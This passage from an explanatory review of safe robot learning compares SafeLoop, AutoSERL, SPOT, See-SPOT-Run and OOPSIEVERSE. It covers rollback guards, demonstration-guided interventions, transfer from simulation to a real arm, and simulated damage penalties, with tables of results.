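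Early aborts would help keep a stacking robot from pushing cubes off the table, but not from toppling a tower. After the robot had lost a few cubes over the edge, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ should be low for such pushes. But $Q_{\text{reset}}$ would be high for toppling a tower, because that brings the scene closer to its starting state. The robot would still need a reward for progress to learn to leave the tower standing.

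### Rolling back a trained robot

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for robots that have finished learning. The robots' policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SafeLoop adds two parts and leaves the policies unchanged.

The first is a danger predictor, which uses the last three camera frames, the arm's own sensors and the proposed movement to predict two kinds of hazard. Body hazards are collisions and an arm that is stuck or out of control. Object hazards are drops, topples and disturbing objects unrelated to the task. For each kind, the predictor outputs the probability of a hazard within a fixed number of steps and the time until it happens, as a fraction of that period. If the period were 20 steps, a collision 5 steps away would have a time of 0.25.

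The second part is a small network that decides about once a second whether to let the robot continue, store the arm's current joint positions as a waypoint, or order a rollback. In a rollback, the program picks the stored waypoint with the lowest predicted risk, plans a collision-free path to it and moves the arm there. The policy then proposes new movements. Because these policies choose movements partly at random, the second attempt may avoid the hazard.

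Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 simulated tasks with 16 runs each. The table gives the results for π0, one of the three policies they guarded. A run counts as hazardous if it contained at least one hazard of that kind.

| Guard | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New proposal without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
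| Rollback at fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Asking for a new proposal on the spot prevented most of the object hazards that SafeLoop prevented, but few of the body hazards. An arm that has wedged itself against something needs to move away first, and a new proposal from the same position may not achieve that. The learned decisions add less, avoiding body hazards in about 8 more runs out of 384 than fixed thresholds did, a difference that could be due to chance. A guard that stopped the robot at the first warning completed almost no tasks.

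SafeLoop also compared well with SAFE, an earlier failure detector. When SAFE was used to make the robot backtrack, 4.4% of runs had body hazards, slightly fewer than with SafeLoop, but 9.9% had object hazards, which was more than with SafeLoop. SAFE's warnings about objects often came only after the robot had dropped something.

On a real robot, Lou and colleagues ran 25 trials each of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same. They adapted the danger predictor with labeled images from the real robot but used the decision network unchanged from the simulator. This worked because the decision network's only inputs are joint positions, risk estimates and a few facts about the guard's state, which differ less between simulator and reality than images do.

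A rollback restores the arm's position but not the scene. If the robot is about to release a cube off center, moving back gives it another chance to place the cube. If the cube has already fallen and knocked over the tower, the blocks stay where they fell. In the simulated tests, the program could restore the simulator's saved state when the arm failed to move back, which is impossible with a real robot. The policy also learns nothing from the rollback, so it may make the same mistake on the next attempt. SafeLoop limits how often it rolls back to avoid endless loops.

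### One demonstration as a guide

Recovery RL and SOOPER, like Leave No Trace, intervene while the robot is still learning, but they need a learned estimate of danger. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that estimate with geometry. Its system, AutoSERL, learns on a real arm from the first action and uses a single recorded demonstration to keep the arm near a path known to work.

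The program compares the gripper's position with a short window of the demonstrated path. The window moves forward one point at each step. If the gripper is more than 2 centimeters from the nearest point in the window, the program checks the angle between the direction of the path and the direction from the gripper to that point. If the angle is above 90 degrees, the point lies behind the gripper and the program does not intervene. Otherwise, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 5 millimeters of the point. For example, if the path leads right and the gripper has drifted 3 centimeters below it, the planner brings the gripper back when the nearest point in the window is above and slightly to the right, but not when it is above and to the left.

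A second rule applies when the robot is stuck. Before training, the researchers mark two points on the demonstrated path, a safe one away from the target object and one where the held object is in stable contact with the target. If the gripper is between these points and has advanced less than 5 millimeters along the path in 20 steps, the arm returns to the safe point and replays the demonstrated movement up to the point of contact. The robot then continues on its own. The learner stores these interventions as examples and also learns the task from them.

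Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches both rules off permanently. Without this step, a robot learning to open a drawer improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot had come to rely on the corrections, or that the program had misclassified small, careful movements as being stuck.

The researchers compared AutoSERL with SERL, the learning system it builds on, and with HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. Both older systems started with 20 demonstrations. They tested each finished policy 50 times, without interventions and always from the same starting arrangement.

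| Task | Training time, AutoSERL and SERL | Successes, AutoSERL | Successes, SERL | Time HIL-SERL needed for 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 50 | 20 | 6 min |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 50 | 0 | 8 min |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 min | 50 | 0 | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 50 | 6 | 60 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 50 | 0 | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 50 | 0 | 45 min |

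The geometric rules therefore guided learning about as well as a human supervisor, although a person still had to label each success. The robot also did more than copy the demonstration, since its first fully successful policy for the power plug took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

Liu and colleagues designed the rules partly to prevent collisions, but they measured only efficiency (success rates and training times) and did not count collisions or instances of excessive force. The rules contain no information about obstacles except that the demonstrator stayed clear of them, so an obstacle 1 centimeter from the path would not trigger an intervention. When the researchers kept the first rule but removed the second, the robot learned worse than with neither, apparently because the path led it into tight spots it couldn't escape.

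All six tasks involve one object in the robot's hand and one target, so replaying the same movement makes sense. In stacking, the cubes start in different places each time, so a replayed grasp would miss unless the program first adjusted the path to the cube's new position.

### SPOT on the real arm

The other way to limit damage is to let the robot make its early mistakes in simulation. Hundt and colleagues trained SPOT on a real arm and in simulation, then ran the simulation-trained policies on the real arm without further training. The earlier and final versions of their paper report different policies.

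| Task | Where the robot trained | Training actions | Trials completed | Action efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of four | Real arm | 2,500 | 82% | 60% |
| Stack of four, earlier version | Simulator | 10,000 | 90% | 59% |
| Stack of four, final version | Simulator | 20,000 | 100% | 61% |
| Row of four, earlier version | Simulator | 10,000 | 80% | 71% |
| Row of four, final version | Simulator | 20,000 | 100% | 59% |

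The configuration in the last row of the table, which used the action mask and the progress reward, was the best at completing rows. A policy trained without the mask was more efficient, at 83%, so the mask's advantage in simulation did not carry over to efficiency. In the earlier version, every failure to complete a row came from a software error, in which the program that checks rows ended the trial too soon.

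The tests had few trials. The commands jhu-lcsr published for the final stacking and row tests stop after 10 trials, though the row log contains 11. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The 82% for the policy trained on the real arm would fit 9 successes in 11 trials, in which case its disadvantage would be due to two failures. The row log also shows 86 actions for the 11 rows, which is an efficiency of 51% by direct count, somewhat below the published 59%.

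The simulated robot had at least four times as much practice as the real one, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated practice is better than real practice. Training on the real arm took about 12 hours at 20 seconds per action. The 10,000 simulated actions took about 48 hours, since the simulator ran no faster than the real robot. The simulator's advantage was that nobody had to watch the arm or fetch cubes, and no fall could damage anything.

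However, a policy trained in simulation to clear toys from a table did not transfer to the real arm. A policy trained on the real arm reached a grasp success rate of 75% after 1,000 actions and cleared 20 toys in its single test trial.

Hundt and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to the depth images, which resemble real ones more closely in simulation than color images do. They expect that the network relies mainly on depth, not color, for stacks and rows. The stacking policy also worked in changing sunlight, which alters colors far more than measured heights. They suggest that this difference between depth and color may also explain the failure with toys, presumably because color matters more there, and that training with random textures or similar methods might help.

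This is plausible, but they did not establish it and left the difference between the tasks for future work. The physics may also matter. A simulated cube behaves much like a real one, whereas a push against a pile of irregular toys depends on friction and exact shapes. Training on depth images alone would help separate the two explanations, because if the toy task still failed to transfer, color could not be the main reason.

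### Reusing trained policies

A robot can avoid exploration on a new task altogether if it can reuse what it learned on old ones. See-SPOT-Run, the system in the 2021 paper on SPOT policies, does this with two simulated demonstrations and no further training. Its developers trained SPOT policies on four tasks: building a stack, taking one apart, making a row, and building an upright two-by-two square of cubes. They then treated each task in turn as new and gave the system only the policies for the other three.

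The last layer of a SPOT network turns a list of 64 numbers for each possible action into a Q-value. See-SPOT-Run removes that layer and uses the lists as descriptions of the actions. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. For every combination of policy and demonstration, it searches the live scene for the action whose description is closest to that of the demonstrated action. Three policies and two demonstrations produce six candidates.
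2. It checks each candidate by searching in the opposite direction, for the action in the demonstration that best matches the candidate.
3. It performs the candidate whose return match lands closest to the action in the original demonstration.

Suppose the demonstrator placed a cube on top of a stack. One candidate leads back to a point 5 pixels from that placement, and another leads back to a loose cube 100 pixels away. The robot performs the first. In simulation, the robot completed 36% of trials with this return check and 13% when it chose the closest description instead.

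On the real arm, See-SPOT-Run completed 90% of unstacking trials, 30% of stacks, 30% of rows and 10% of squares. It got through an average of 82% of the steps, so many failures came close to the goal. It was particularly weak at recovery, finishing only 19% of the simulated trials in which something had gone wrong, compared with 90% for policies trained on the task itself. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so they don't show how to respond to one.

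See-SPOT-Run therefore avoids accidents during exploration, but the robot makes errors because it has not practiced the task. This may be worthwhile when the objects are cubes, since the method saves tens of thousands of training actions. If the objects are fragile, a robot that fails 60% of its trials may do as much damage as one that is learning.

### What a simulator has to represent

The simulator used to train SPOT had to reproduce heights, grasps and falls well enough for the robot to learn to stack cubes. The reward did not depend on how hard the gripper squeezed or how fast a cube hit the table. A policy trained this way may transfer perfectly to a real table and still break a glass, because breaking things had no consequence in training.

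*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds such consequences to two existing household simulators. Each part of each object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses health when damaged. An object's health is that of its worst part. Damage can be mechanical (from impacts and pressure), thermal (from heat or cold), or caused by contact with liquids. Only one of the simulators tracks temperatures and liquids, so the other can represent only mechanical damage.

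For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on a part into a component along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which is large in an impact, and a component across it, $F_\perp$, which is large when something squeezes the part without moving it. The damage in one time step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the material is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can bear, and $\Lambda$ is how quickly it breaks beyond that. Suppose a glass has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $E = 20$ and $\Lambda = 0.5$, and the gripper squeezes it with forces of 10 and 40. The glass loses $0.5 \times (50 - 20) = 15$ points per step and has none left after seven steps. If the designer had set $E$ to 60 by mistake, the same squeeze would do no damage, and a robot would learn that it is harmless. People have to choose these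 values for every object.

Losing health doesn't change how a simulated object moves. A cracked egg still behaves like a whole one, so the robot can complete its task with it. The robot therefore has no reason to be careful unless the designer subtracts the damage from the reward or ends the episode when something breaks.

Balaji and colleagues used the simulators to test GR00T, a general-purpose vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, with 30 attempts per task. A safe completion is one without any damage.

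| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |

This model would score highly on most of these tasks in an ordinary benchmark. The exact gap depends on the damage settings, since more contacts count as damage when $E$ is lower, but a robot that damages something in nearly every attempt to open a microwave has a problem that does not show up in success rates.

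The damage signal also worked as a penalty in reinforcement learning. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate completed the task safely in more than 80% of attempts when trained with the penalty, and almost never when trained without it. Further training with the penalty raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects. These figures are for the policies after training. During training, the robots could break any number of simulated objects, which is the reason for using a simulator.

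Balaji and colleagues tested whether the caution transfers to a real arm by running two sets of policies on two tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water near a laptop. Both sets had learned in the simulator by copying demonstrations. One set copied demonstrations from people who saw no damage readings. The other copied only demonstrations in which no object's health fell below 95, because the researchers had discarded the rest. Each set had 20 trials, 10 per task.

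| Demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage readings | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging ones removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe behavior, such as toppling a fragile object or wetting a laptop, fell from 15 trials to 3, a statistically significant drop. The simulated damage only had to rank careful demonstrations above careless ones, not match real damage exactly.

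The test doesn't show whether caution transfers from simulation to a real robot when policies must work out object positions from images, because its policies received the positions directly. Differences between simulated and real images may have caused SPOT's toy-clearing policy to fail. The test also doesn't show whether caution learned by trial and error transfers, because its policies had copied demonstrations. A reinforcement learner searches for whatever earns the most reward, including contacts that the damage formula wrongly treats as harmless, whereas a person giving a demonstration has little reason to look for them.
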